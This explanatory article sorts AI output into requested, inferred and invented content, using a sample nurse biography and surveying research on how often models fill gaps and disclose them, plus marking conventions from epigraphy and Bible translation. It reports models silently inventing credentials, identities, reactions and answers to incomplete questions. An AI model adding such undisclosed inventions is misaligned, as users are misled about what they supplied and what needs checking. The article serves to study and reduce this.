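# Marking which parts of an AI output were requested, inferred or invented

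## What counts as requested, inferred or invented?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text or computer code in response to a written request, and related models generate pictures. The request almost never specifies everything the result must contain. Someone who asks for a wedding invitation may give two names and a date but not the wording, language or dress code, so the model has to fill those in. The result usually doesn't show which parts came from the user and which the model added. The model can mark its additions with a bracket, a colour, a note or a list of assumptions, so that the user knows what to check. Marking them requires a way to sort the parts of an output by where they came from.

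Each part of an AI output is requested, inferred or invented. *Requested* content is what the user stated, supplied or directly asked for. *Inferred* content is anything the user did not state but that the request, its context or common convention gives a reason to include. It is a *default* if the only reason is convention or the model's habit. *Invented* content is a specific detail with no basis in the request, its context or any source, even if it is true. Inferred and invented content are both *additions*, and an addition that the output does not disclose is a *silent addition*.

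### A nurse's biography

Suppose a conference speaker asks a model to write a short biography for the programme and gives it three details: the name Robin Hale, the city Leeds, and the job of nurse on a children's ward. The model writes, "Robin Hale is an award-winning nurse on a children's ward in Leeds. She brings over ten years' experience to her work."

The name, city, job and short length are requested. The formal tone and third person are defaults, since Hale asked for neither but conference programmes nearly always use them. "Award-winning" and "over ten years' experience" are invented, because Hale gave no information about prizes or length of service and the model had no other source.

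"She" is harder to classify. A third-person biography in English usually needs a pronoun, but Robin can be a man's or a woman's name, so "she" is probably based on the job. *Reinforcing intensive motherhood*, a study of gender bias in language models, cites an experiment by Ghosh and Caliskan in which ChatGPT had to replace neutral pronouns with "he" or "she" and tended to use "he" for doctors and "she" for nurses.

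Models follow habits of this kind when they invent numbers too. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) had ChatGPT (the GPT-4o mini model, in June 2024) write 34,560 résumés, each from a name and one of 54 occupations. The applicants were imaginary, so the model had to make up their ages, graduation dates and years of experience. On average, applicants with female names came out 1.6 years younger than those with male names and had 0.92 fewer years of relevant experience.

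That regularity does not by itself make a detail "inferred". Every word a model writes has some statistical cause, so if habit were enough, nothing would count as invented. Habit can justify a default when the model is choosing among acceptable ways of doing the job, such as a tone or a date format. But a specific claim about a particular person needs evidence about that person, and the fact that most nurses are women is weak evidence about Robin Hale. Using some pronoun is therefore a default, but the gender it implies is roughly on the border between inferred and invented.

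### Entailment, emphasis and missing words

Content is still requested if the output rewords it without adding information, as when "nurse" becomes "works as a nurse". "Works in health care" is inferred, because Hale never typed it but it follows from being a nurse. Entailed content like this is the safest kind of inferred content, since no reading of the request makes it false.

Rewording becomes an addition when the new phrase supports conclusions that the old one did not. For example, changing "nurse on a children's ward" to "specialist in children's nursing" suggests a qualification. The ward is requested, but the qualification is invented. Leaving out a word can have the same effect. If Hale had typed "acting ward manager" and the draft had "ward manager", the claim would be larger than Hale's even though every word was Hale's own. A word-by-word comparison would find no added word to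 mark, so the classification has to apply to claims rather than words.

These cases are common in résumé rewriting, the nearest real task. In *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring*, Takano (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite ten synthetic résumés to suit job advertisements, and a model from another company classified whatever the originals did not support. One batch of 60 rewrites contained 244 new unsupported claims, 94 altered claims, 47 credentials or skills from a list of plausible ones the candidate lacked, 22 dropped qualifiers (words such as "basic" or "prototype") and 6 invented identities. The model invented the identities because the résumés had no names on them. A human reviewer with a list of the true claims then removed all six identities but fixed only 12 of the 22 dropped qualifiers, which is unsurprising because a missing word is easier to overlook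 than a made-up name. In a separate blind check of 20 outputs, the reviewer and the judging model disagreed on three, all of them borderline embellishments. Takano was the only reviewer, so the rates may not carry over to other people.

### A definition from programming

The most exact account of an unstated choice comes from software engineering. Wu (2026), in *AssumptionMiner*, which describes a tool for listing a coding model's unstated decisions, defines an *implicit assumption* as a proposition that meets three conditions:

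1. The prompt does not state it.
2. The code behaves as if it held.
3. At least one alternative would also satisfy the prompt but would give meaningfully different code.

The two versions count as "meaningfully different" if they behave differently on at least one input that the prompt does not rule out. One of Wu's prompts asks for two numbers in a list that add up to a target. GPT-4o's seven-line solution returned the positions of the numbers instead of the numbers themselves. When no pair existed, it returned an empty list, though an error message would also have satisfied the prompt.

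Two developers, one of them Wu, checked 111 candidate assumptions and gave the same verdict on 110. The one candidate that both rejected restated a requirement of the prompt. But GPT-4o had proposed the candidates, so the agreement indicates that people can recognise an assumption when they see it. It doesn't show whether they would find the same ones unaided. The test also has to be read broadly, even for code. Wu counts choosing a fast method over a slow one as an assumption, although both return the same answers and differ only in running time or memory.

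In Hale's biography, the definition's first condition rules out "nurse" as an assumption. The third rules out "works in health care", because no alternative to it would fit the request. Content that the request entails is inferred, but it isn't an assumption. The definition still has two difficulties.

A biography can't be tested by running it, as a program can. The closest substitute is to ask whether an addition would make a reader believe something different about Hale, which flags "award-winning" but not the formal tone. Hale may care about the tone, though, and then the better test is whether the user would have wanted to choose it. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) avoids the problem by turning the request into a formal query. The program must do everything in the query and may do more, and a comparison collects whatever appears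 only in the program. This method doesn't work for ordinary prose, which doesn't provide a formal request and a formal output to compare.

The second difficulty goes deeper. Wu's definition separates additions from requested content but does not separate inferred from invented: "award-winning" meets all three conditions exactly as the formal tone does. In code this seldom matters, because whoever writes a function gets to decide what it returns when no pair exists. Nobody who drafts a biography gets to decide whether Robin Hale has won an award. Prose about real people therefore needs a further question, whether anything supports the claim. (Code is not wholly exempt. A program that reads 03/04 as the third of April makes a claim about somebody's data file, and the claim can be wrong.)

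In images, too many details meet the conditions for an assumption. A sentence can leave out the colour of a uniform, but a picture of a nurse on a children's ward has to show the uniform in some colour, give the nurse a face and either put a poster on the wall or leave it bare. Each of these details is unstated, present in the result and replaceable, so a complete list of assumptions would be endless and somebody has to decide which ones matter. The picture's purpose also matters. A blue uniform on a generic nurse is a default, but a made-up face in a picture meant to show Hale is an invented fact about a person. Purpose matters in fiction too, because a user who asks for a story has asked for invention.

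### Truth, confidence and authorship

Where a detail came from doesn't determine whether it is true. Even if Hale has twelve years' experience, "over ten years" is still invented, because the model had no basis for it. "Leeds" would be requested but false if Hale had moved to Bradford last month and typed the old city out of habit.

Research on model errors, usually called hallucinations, makes a related distinction. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in their survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, separate *factual* errors, where the output conflicts with the world or presents something unverifiable as fact, from *faithfulness* errors, where it departs from the user's instructions or material. A draft that put Hale in Sheffield would contain a faithfulness error even if Hale had just moved there. The word "award-winning" conflicts with nothing Hale typed, but it is a factual error if there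 is no award.

Many researchers use a wider test of faithfulness, which counts anything the source does not support against the output. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) formally distinguishes this test from a factual one. Given a reference text R and the individual claims c in an answer, the faithfulness test flags the answer if R fails to establish some c (R ⊭ c). The factual test flags it only if R contradicts some c (R ⊨ ¬c), or if some c is a specific claim and untrue, so a true extra detail fails only the faithfulness test.

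The choice of test can change results a lot. Valjakka and colleagues had people check 900 answers to short questions for factual errors, then gave the same answers to seven LLM judges. For one set of 300 answers, GPT-5.4 with a faithfulness instruction flagged 144 of the 147 that the human annotator had passed. With a factual instruction, it wrongly flagged 40. Claude Opus 4.7 went only from 28 to 24, so the two models evidently applied the same loose instruction differently. The answers came from small, older models, but whichever model wrote the output, a fact-checker will pass an invented detail that happens to be true, while a detector of unsupported content will flag it. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses separate instructions for the two jobs, one for claims that reliable evidence refutes and one for invented details presented as established fact.

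An output can be entirely accurate and still answer a request the user didn't make. *Beyond Facts* (Hao, Yu and You, 2025) gives an example in which a user asked GPT-4o to summarise an article but didn't attach one, and the model produced a factually accurate summary of an article that did not exist.

A model can be confident about a detail the user never specified, so a detail that stays constant when a request is run many times was not necessarily settled by the user. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) gives evidence of this from programming tasks with information missing. Inconsistency between solutions was 2.79 times as high as on the original tasks, yet the models still converged on a single interpretation for a large fraction of the incomplete tasks. Similarly, a model could write "she" in all 25 drafts even though Hale never asked for it.

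These distinctions don't depend on whether an AI system made the work. A label like those platforms attach to AI-made images would cover the whole biography, including the name Hale typed, and Hale could have invented an award without any software.

### A gradient, and whose knowledge counts

The three classes have no sharp boundaries. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) sorted 2,044 sentences from LLM summaries of documents by how much support each had. Their main labels apply to Hale's biography as follows.

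| Label in Ding and colleagues | Share of sentences | Equivalent in the biography | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | 61% | "a nurse in Leeds" | Requested |
| Implicitly supported | 13% | "works in health care" | Inferred |
| Needs outside knowledge | 9% | "based in Yorkshire" | Inferred |
| Fabricated | 12% | "award-winning" | Invented |
| Contradicting | about 3% | "a nurse in Sheffield" | Invented, and in conflict with the request |

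The match is imperfect because Ding and colleagues let annotators search the web, so a correct guess could end up in the third row. Classifying by origin would keep it in the fourth.

Readers disagree about the third row. In one of the documents, the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986; in the summary, he had won the Masters Tournament six times. Readers who know that the winner gets a green jacket see a paraphrase, while others see a new claim. The same is true of "based in Yorkshire", which also assumes that Leeds means the English city and not the one in Alabama.

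Whether content counts as inferred or invented also depends on the reader's professional training. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026), a study from the company Augnito, examined clinical notes that a model had written from 100 conversations between doctors and patients. A judge that accepted only explicit statements flagged 35.2% of the content on average. A judge that also accepted what a trained clinician would infer, such as a likely ulcer from burning stomach pain and antacid use, flagged 9.1%, close to the human figure of 10.4%. The judge and the humans may still have flagged different claims. The categories on the paper's own scale are also hard to separate. Its example of overreach, a family history of diabetes in the notes of a patient who reported no family history, is a plain contradiction.

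Invention also has degrees. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) grades additions in machine translation from text completely detached from the source down to a couple of plausible words, and reports that the smallest are extremely hard to detect reliably. "Award-winning" is an addition of that size. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), only 6.0% of the references that failed a database check were outright fabrications, while 58.3% closely resembled real publications. Some of the 58.3% may be real papers that narrowly missed the matching threshold, but distortion still seems more common than invention from nothing.

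Whenever people talk, they leave some things for the listener to infer. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) summarises Grice's theory of conversation, in which a cooperative speaker gives as much information as the listener needs and asserts nothing without evidence, and the listener works out the rest from context. Hale leaves out "in English" because any sensible listener would supply it. Under the same theory, the model should not mention the award, because it has no evidence for it.

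What a listener can infer from a request depends on the context. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request underspecified when it and the available context don't together settle what the user intends, so the same words can be underspecified in one conversation and complete in another. If Hale had pasted in instructions from the organisers that called for the third person, its use in the same draft would be requested content instead of a default. If an earlier message had mentioned a nursing prize, "award-winning" would have a basis too.

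## How often do models fill gaps, and how often do they say so?

Language models fill most of the gaps that researchers leave in requests, usually without saying so in the output. The evidence that they fill gaps is much better than the evidence that they usually don't say so, because many experiments test whether a model guesses well, but only a few count how often the answer discloses a guess. Those few use narrow material, such as short factual questions and statistical code.

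### Unstated requirements

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, tested whether models meet requirements that a prompt leaves out. They focused on developers, who write one prompt and then rely on it for thousands of outputs. For each of three tasks (travel advice, product descriptions and explanations of code), they listed 20 requirements that a developer might plausibly have, such as a weather warning or a summary at the top. Each prompt stated ten of the 20. Automated checkers, which agreed with a human reviewer 95.6% of the time, then recorded whether the outputs met the other ten.

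In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They did best on formatting (70.7%) and worst on requirements that apply only to some inputs (22.9%), like the weather warning.

The guesses were also unstable. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and of Llama 3, and found that accuracy fell by more than 20% after an update for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. One GPT-4o update made outputs 48% less likely to be easy to skim. Accuracy also varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt when a requirement was unstated as when it was stated. Stating every requirement doesn't fully solve the problem, because models follow each one less reliably when there are many. They followed a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt, but GPT-4o's rate was 85.0% when there were 19.

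All of these models except o3-mini date from 2024. The closest work to a replication is by the same team, which added health advice and lesson planning. There the models guessed 25.1% of unstated requirements, and regressions after updates were again about twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones (4.3% against 2.3%). The team reports that the results also hold for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a reasoning model from 2025.

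Studies of code generation have found similar results. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) cites the Orchid benchmark, in which two programs written from the same ambiguous request behaved differently on 28% of inputs when one model wrote both, and on 57% when different models wrote them. A developer who switches models therefore gets different guesses. Running the same model again often won't expose these guesses. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, all ten attempts at an incomplete task behaved identically on 50.3% to 73.0% of tasks, depending on the model and the benchmark.

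Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested unstated requirements that take more thought in *Implicit Intelligence*. They put 16 models in charge of a simulated iPhone and gave them 205 simple-sounding requests. In one, the user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so that each of them can listen to a podcast through one earbud. The agent must also switch the sound to mono and correct a left-right balance that is set far to one side, neither of which the user mentions. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every hidden requirement in 48.3% of scenarios.

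The benchmark kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed, and the agents couldn't ask questions, so this rate doesn't measure how often models fail in ordinary use. The ranking of the models is more informative. Newer models don't always guess better, since GPT-5 passed 44.9% of scenarios and its successor, GPT-5.1, passed only 20.5%.

### Questions with a piece missing

Unlike those studies, *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) recorded whether the output disclosed its guesses. It used 142 factual questions from three standard question sets (TriviaQA, MMLU and TruthfulQA), each paired with a second version that left out the person or thing the question was about. A question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five open-weight models, which anyone can download, answered both versions: Nemotron 3 Super, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B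 and two generations of Gemma (3 27B and 4 31B).

The model received 710 incomplete questions. It asked for the missing information or gave no answer in 239 cases (33.7%). It attempted the other 471, but named the referent it had assumed or noted that something was missing in only 27 of them (5.7%). Its answers to the remaining 444, about 63% of all the incomplete questions, read as if the question had been complete. Of the attempted answers, 52.0% were wrong, compared with 39.1% for the complete questions.

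Cautious wording didn't make up for the missing disclosures. Wrong answers contained a hedge such as "I think" or "might" 27.3% of the time when the question was incomplete and 22.3% when it was complete, a difference that could easily be chance. Sadi and colleagues also measured how well wording separated wrong answers from right ones in general. The AUROC was 0.56, where 1 means wrong answers always have more cautious wording than right ones and 0.5 means wording doesn't help tell them apart.

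The 5.7% figure could be somewhat low. The researchers searched for disclosures by matching text, which misses unusual phrasing. Their standing instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" also gave the models a reason to leave out a note. Some of the shortened questions still pointed strongly to one answer, so the models had little to disclose.

A model can also word a sentence to avoid filling a gap. The same study had the models complete 300 sentences about a nurse, much like the one about Robin Hale. They used "she" in 117 sentences, "he" in one, and "they" or no pronoun in the other 182.

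Models seem more likely to ask when the gap is obvious. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) used 575 questions that look complete but have several possible answers, such as who played Annie, which depends on the film. Ten older models, among them GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, typically answered over 95% of the time and asked a clarifying question at most about 5% of the time. The difference between 5% and 33.7% may be partly because the models with the higher rate are newer, but "this chief" also makes it clear that something is missing, and the question about Annie doesn't.

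When Su and Cardie asked the models directly whether a question was ambiguous, most recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. They take this as evidence that models notice ambiguity but don't show it. They are probably partly right, but the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so part of the score comes from their tendency to say yes. The study doesn't measure how often models disclose their assumptions, because it would have counted an answer that named the assumed film as an ordinary answer.

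Hao and colleagues removed whole documents. They use the term *intent hallucination* for output that leaves out part of the request or responds to something that was never in it. In half of their benchmark, each task needs several texts but one is missing, and the right response is to point that out. Seven models from 2024 gave a perfect response only 4% to 29% of the time, depending on the model and the task. Any shortfall ruled out a perfect score, so the other responses did not all contain inventions. Some models changed the task, without saying so, into one they could do with the texts they had.

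Hao and colleagues read through the failures and found that some responses treated a made-up article as real, while others acknowledged that it was hypothetical and then carried on. Only the first kind is a silent addition, but the paper doesn't give the number of each.

### Instructions, forms and newer models

A model's usual rate of gap-filling isn't fixed. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, gave two small models three-part questions with reference material that often covered only some of the parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts the material didn't cover, and Llama 3.1 8B about 90%. Mohammadi then added one sentence, which told the models to use only the material and to say so where it didn't cover something. The rates fell to 0% and 6%. (These are rates of filling, not of silent filling, because a claim counted even if the answer hedged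 it.)

The additions that remained after the instruction were mostly exaggerations. If the material said that most programmes require a test score of 6.5, for example, an answer might say that 6.5 is required. Takano's résumés lost qualifiers in a similar way. Such small additions are hard to count. Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as the judge, flagged an added claim in 2% of Haiku's answers on covered parts, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged one in 17% of the same answers. The study is a pilot with 30 cases, all written by one person, so the large drop after the instruction is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

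The format of the answer can matter even more. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) showed 13 models a social media post with 12,400 likes and no visible replies, and asked how people were reacting. The models answered in free text, in a form that allowed "insufficient evidence" or a blank in every field, or in a form that required a real value in every field. Both forms were in JSON, a format of named fields that programs can read. The table gives the share of the four commercial models' answers that contained an invented reaction.

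| Model | Free text | Form with a way out | Form with required values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% (mostly refused) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% (always refused) |

All nine open-weight models invented a reaction every time on the required form. GPT-5.5 did too, but it was almost perfectly honest in prose, so the cause can't be that it failed to notice the replies were missing. A second test, about a customer's phone call that nobody had transcribed, suggests why. GPT-5.5 picked a mood for the customer from a fixed list in 20 of 20 trials, but it never invented a quotation, because a text field has room for "no quote available". A model can disclose a gap only if the format leaves room to do so. Developers can't rely on an instruction like Mohammadi's to fix this, because telling models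 not to infer the mood made no difference on the required form for four of the six that Usman tried.

*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) covers 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including the newest in any of these studies. One task was to write a program that helps a child-welfare hotline decide which reports to investigate. The past records include children whose families were investigated and perhaps helped. A program that learns from all the records can therefore rate a child as low-risk when the child was safe because of that help. The basic request didn't mention this problem.

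None of the 169 usable programs from the six older models dealt with the problem, compared with 34 of 150 programs from five newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Disclosure improved much more, with the accompanying explanation describing the problem in 17% of the older models' responses and 80% of the newer ones'. In 86 of the 150 newer responses, the explanation described the problem but the program did not deal with it. Of those 86, 63 included an explicit warning that the predictions did not show what would happen without an investigation. On a similar health-care task the newer models did worse, and 87 of 150 responses neither fixed the problem nor mentioned it.

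Zhang and Coston also tried telling the models to learn only from the cases where nobody intervened. This method is sound only under certain conditions, for example that no unrecorded factor influenced both the decision and the outcome. Such a condition appeared in 13 of the older models' 534 responses (2.4%) and 95 of the newer models' 450 (21.1%). Much of the improvement came from Opus 5.5. On the child-welfare task, 29 of its 30 responses included a condition, compared with 25 of 120 from the other four newer models combined. The model didn't choose these assumptions, since the request dictated the method, but a user who relies on the program needs to know them just as much.

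### Good guesses and silent guesses

Most of the time people want the gaps filled. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that people often omit what seems obvious to them. Hale left out the language of the biography for that reason, and a question about it would only be a nuisance. Extra detail in a prompt can also do harm. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) describes 47 programming problems on which a vaguer or less complete prompt turned failures into passes for at least two models and made none worse.

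A model may miss what seems obvious to the person asking, though. Choi, Son and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Leave Unsaid*, collected 653 real questions with pictures from Korean websites and rewrote each to spell out what the asker had left implicit. On the rewritten questions, GPT-5's score rose from 48.0% to 57.6%, and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano's rose from 21.2% to 43.0%. The researchers had removed the easy questions, so rewriting probably helps less with ordinary ones.

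Guessing well and disclosing guesses are separate abilities, and Zhang and Coston's results include examples of each without the other. When told the method, the newer models wrote suitable programs every time but usually left out the conditions. In a task about job training, one response used the wrong records but included a plain warning that its predictions therefore didn't show what people would earn without training. An accuracy test would pass the first kind of response and fail the second, although a user could learn what to check only from the second.

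Better guessing can make silence more of a problem, because rare errors are harder to find. Yang and colleagues give a formula for how many outputs a developer has to read to catch a broken requirement:

N = log(1 − p) / log(1 − r·v·n)

Here p is how sure the developer wants to be of catching a failure, r is the share of outputs to which the requirement applies, v is the share of those outputs that break the requirement, and n is the chance that the developer notices a failure when it occurs. If the requirement applies to a fifth of outputs, half of those break it and the developer never misses a failure, 95% certainty takes 29 outputs. If the model improves and breaks the requirement only a tenth of the time, the number rises to 149. A note that discloses the guess could alert the developer at the first output. The note is less useful when the model acts instead of writing. *Coding Agents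 Are Guessing* (2026) found that an agent with an unclear target may change the wrong system before anyone reads the note.

### Disclosure in ordinary use

None of these studies measured how often models disclose their additions in everyday conversations. Choi and colleagues started from real questions but scored only whether the answers were right. Most of the others created the gaps themselves, usually by deleting something. These artificial gaps may not match what users leave out, even when the wording looks realistic. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of research agents, GPT-4o could tell machine-made vague queries from real ones only 54% to 58% of the time. Everyday conversations also have earlier messages, follow-up questions and the chat product's hidden instructions, any of which could raise or lower the disclosure rate.

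The disclosure counts are also per answer, not per addition. That is reasonable for a question with one missing name, but a draft of Hale's biography could flag "award-winning" but not the ten years' experience and still count as an answer with a disclosure. Long documents and pictures contain many additions, and there is no rate for how often these occur, whether disclosed or not. To calculate one, researchers would need a sample of real conversations, which are mostly held by AI companies, and a rule for deciding which additions the user would have wanted to know about.

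## How can additions be marked in prose?

Editors of damaged inscriptions and translators of the Bible have long marked their own additions, and some languages have grammar that serves a similar purpose in everyday speech. The problems that editors and translators ran into would also affect marks in a language model's output.

### Brackets, italics and grammar

Most ancient Greek inscriptions have lost some of their letters, and editors often fill the gaps. Under the Leiden Conventions, a set of signs that scholars agreed in 1931, restored letters go in square brackets. For example, if the middle letter of a common word in decrees has worn away, the editor prints *ed[o]xen*, "it was decided". A dot under a letter means that the editor can see part of the letter but not enough to identify it. Dow (1969), in *Conventions in Editing*, tells editors to judge each letter in isolation and to add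 the dot even where the context makes the letter obvious, so the dot records what is visible on the stone rather than how sure the editor is of the word.

The main weakness of the brackets is that they look the same around a certain restoration and a guess. In one of Dow's examples, a list of payments that Greek cities made to Athens, the editors restored 18 lines of cities and amounts where no letter or numeral survives. Restoring the *o* in *edoxen* assumes only that a scribe and a mason followed the usual wording, but restoring the payments assumes that thousands of people paid. This is close to the difference between a default, like the formal tone of Robin Hale's biography, and an invented claim, like the award. When both get the same mark, readers have to sort them, and some give up. Dow mentions a historian who accepted "only what is on the stone" in that edition, and so rejected the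 safe restorations along with the guesses.

Dow's solution was to put a small question mark inside the brackets for anything probable but not certain, and to move mere guesses to the commentary. Dow considered a double question mark for restorations that were only possible, but decided this would be too complicated. The single question mark is in use today. EpiDoc's *Editorial restoration* (2026), part of a set of guidelines for encoding ancient texts on computers, displays a name as "Bon[ifatius?]" when the editor is unsure of the ending.

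Brackets can also disappear when people copy the text. Dow describes an encyclopedia article that quoted an inscription about "elected" court officials without its brackets. Every letter of the Greek word for "elected" except the last was a restoration, and a later editor had explicitly rejected that restoration. Signs can also change meaning. For most of a century, pointed brackets in Greek inscriptions marked text to delete, until the Leiden agreement made them usually mean an addition.

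Bible translators add words when a literal version would be ungrammatical or obscure. In the 1530s, Sebastian Münster of Basel set such words in a different type in a Latin translation of the Hebrew Bible, and the Geneva Bible of 1560 used italics. Modern printings of the King James Version still use them. According to Specht's *The Use of Italics in English Versions of the New Testament*, these printings usually don't explain the italics, so laypeople and even theology students sometimes take them for emphasis. For example, when a prophet tells his sons to saddle the ass, the text continues, "And they saddled *him*." Reading the italics as emphasis suggests that the sons saddled the prophet instead.

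The translators also found it hard to be consistent. In John 14, the words "I am in the Father" have an italic *am* in verse 11 but not in verse 10, although the translators supplied the verb in both. Some of this is carelessness, but Greek often leaves out the verb "to be", so it is debatable whether a translator who writes "am" has added anything. The Revised Standard Version dropped the italics because its committee regarded such words "as an essential part of the translation". The same problem would arise with the "is" in "Robin Hale is a nurse" if a model marked every new word, which is another reason to mark claims instead of words. Specht notes that nobody has invented a way to show which Greek words a translation leaves out. Dropped qualifiers in AI drafts are hard to mark for the same reason.

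In some languages, speakers must mark the source of a statement. The linguist Aikhenvald gives the example of Tariana, a North Arawak language, in which "the dog bit the man" needs a suffix that shows whether the speaker saw it, heard it happen, assumed it or was told about it. English phrases such as "I guess" are optional, so a sentence without one could be something the speaker saw or an unflagged guess. If marks are optional in a model's output, unmarked text is ambiguous in the same way. Compulsory marks remove this ambiguity, but a speaker can still lie by choosing the wrong suffix.

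### Six marks for one draft

Suppose Hale now types "Robin Hale, acting ward manager, children's ward, Leeds", and the model writes, "Robin Hale is the award-winning manager of a children's ward in Leeds. She brings over ten years' experience to the role." The award and the ten years are invented, "she" is a guess, and the model left out "acting". The table shows six ways to mark the draft.

| Form | What Hale would see |
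|---|---|
| Inline tags | Robin Hale is the [invented: award-winning] manager of a children's ward in Leeds. [Guess: She] brings [invented: over ten years'] experience to the role. |
| Blanks | Robin Hale is the acting manager of a children's ward in Leeds and has [number] years' experience. |
| Notes | The draft with a small number after "award-winning", and a note below: "Your details don't mention an award. Please confirm or delete." |
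| Closing list | The clean draft, followed by: "Not in your details: the award, the ten years' experience, the pronoun 'she'." |
| Comparison | Removed: "acting". New: "award-winning", "She brings over ten years' experience to the role". |
| Machine-readable record | Nothing, unless a program displays it: {"text": "award-winning", "origin": "invented"} |

Inline tags sit next to the claim, so Hale sees the warning when reading about the award. But Hale has to remove the tags before sending out the biography, and removing a tag is easier than checking the claim. If Hale deletes only the brackets and labels, the invented award stays in, just as the restored "elected" stayed in the encyclopedia.

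A blank avoids this because the model doesn't invent the detail. Editors of inscriptions also mark gaps they haven't filled. IRT2009's *Epigraphic Conventions*, a guide to the signs in an online edition of inscriptions, has one sign for lost letters that the editor restores and others for gaps left open, including "[ .. c. 4 .. ]" for about four missing letters. Blanks suit names, dates and numbers, but not tone or structure, since the model can't write without choosing some tone. They can also prompt claims that nobody would otherwise have made, such as a claim to an award.

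Notes leave the sentence readable and have room for a reason. A closing list also has room for reasons, and it suits choices that affect the whole text, such as British spelling or the third person. However, its entries are separated from the words they refer to. Hale can easily match "the award" to the right words in a two-sentence biography, but matching a list of 40 assumptions to a 30-page report would take a lot of searching. Anyone who copies only the body of the text loses both the notes and the list.

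A big advantage of the comparison is that ordinary software can make it, while the other forms depend on the model to notice and report its own additions. It is also the most dependable form for showing that the draft left out "acting". It works badly when the user supplies only a few facts, because nearly everything in the draft is new and harmless words like "brings" stand out as much as the award. It works better for rewriting a finished text.

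A machine-readable record can hold much more than a reader would want to see, such as the reason for each choice, without cluttering the page. It can also generate the visible marks. EpiDoc stores restored letters in an element called "supplied", and a stylesheet turns the element into square brackets, so different publishers can display the same record in different styles. Hale could likewise see tags while editing and a clean text afterwards. But the record is lost when someone pastes the clean text into an email.

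### Labels for how a sentence relates to its source

"Invented" and "assumed" describe an addition but don't show how the rest of a sentence relates to the user's material. Zhu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *TROVE*, developed labels for this relationship. For each sentence of a text, a person or model has to find the source sentences it came from and classify each link:

- *Quotation* means that the sentence copies all or part of the source.
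- *Compression* means that it paraphrases or summarises the source.
- *Inference* means that it follows logically from the source, for example by generalising.
- *Others* covers everything else, such as contradiction or negation.

A sentence can have several sources with different labels, such as a quotation from one and an inference from another.

Quotation and compression roughly correspond to requested content, and inference to inferred content. Invented content has no label, because Zhu and colleagues built their dataset from existing collections of questions, answers and summaries rather than model output, and it contains no hallucinated text. A sentence with no source would have no links. The units are also too large for Hale's draft. "Robin Hale is the award-winning manager of a children's ward in Leeds" would probably count as compression, although one word of it is invented. Dropping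 "acting" would also count as compression, since summaries leave words out.

Even people find the labels difficult to assign. GPT-4o suggested the links and labels, and eight graduate students then corrected them, which took about 510 hours for 5,199 sentences. The students' agreement on the source sentences ranged from 0.60 to 0.74, depending on the language and the number of documents, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Their agreement on the type of relationship ranged from 0.49 to 0.62. The students all started from GPT-4o's suggestions, so people working from scratch might agree less.

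The models did much worse at naming the relationship than at finding the source. When a search tool first picked out likely source sentences, Gemini 1.5 Pro did best of the 11 models that Zhu and colleagues tested. It scored 65 out of 100 for finding the right sentences, but only 39 when it also had to name the relationship. GPT-4o labelled 311 of 672 inferences as compression, more than the 299 it labelled correctly. A model that made this mistake while marking its own draft would present its conclusions as the user's statements. These are older models, and newer ones may well do better, but people also disagreed about the labels, which suggests that the labels are part of the difficulty.

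### Labels for software to read

More and more AI output goes to other programs, which can't be expected to interpret a footnote. *Substrate-Provenance Annotation Grammar for Large-Language-Model Output* (Morrison, 2026) proposes labels that software could read. It is an individual draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The draft has no formal standing because no IETF working group or other publication stream has adopted it, and it expires on 10 February 2027 unless Morrison renews it.

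Under the proposal, each factual claim can carry a label that names the kind of outside source the model checked. Version 1.0 lists seven kinds, all technical, such as a file's contents, its modification time or a code repository's history. A claim with no outside support gets the label "unverified-inference", and one that the model checked too long ago gets "decayed-to-uncertainty". The label can follow the sentence in brackets or go in a separate data field, and it can include the time of the check and a reference for repeating it.

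The list is closed so that a model can't invent a new kind of source to support its own claims. Software treats any label it doesn't recognise as "unverified-inference". The receiving program can also require support from several kinds of source before it acts on a claim. Morrison suggests two kinds if the action affects only the program's own data, and three if it affects anything outside.

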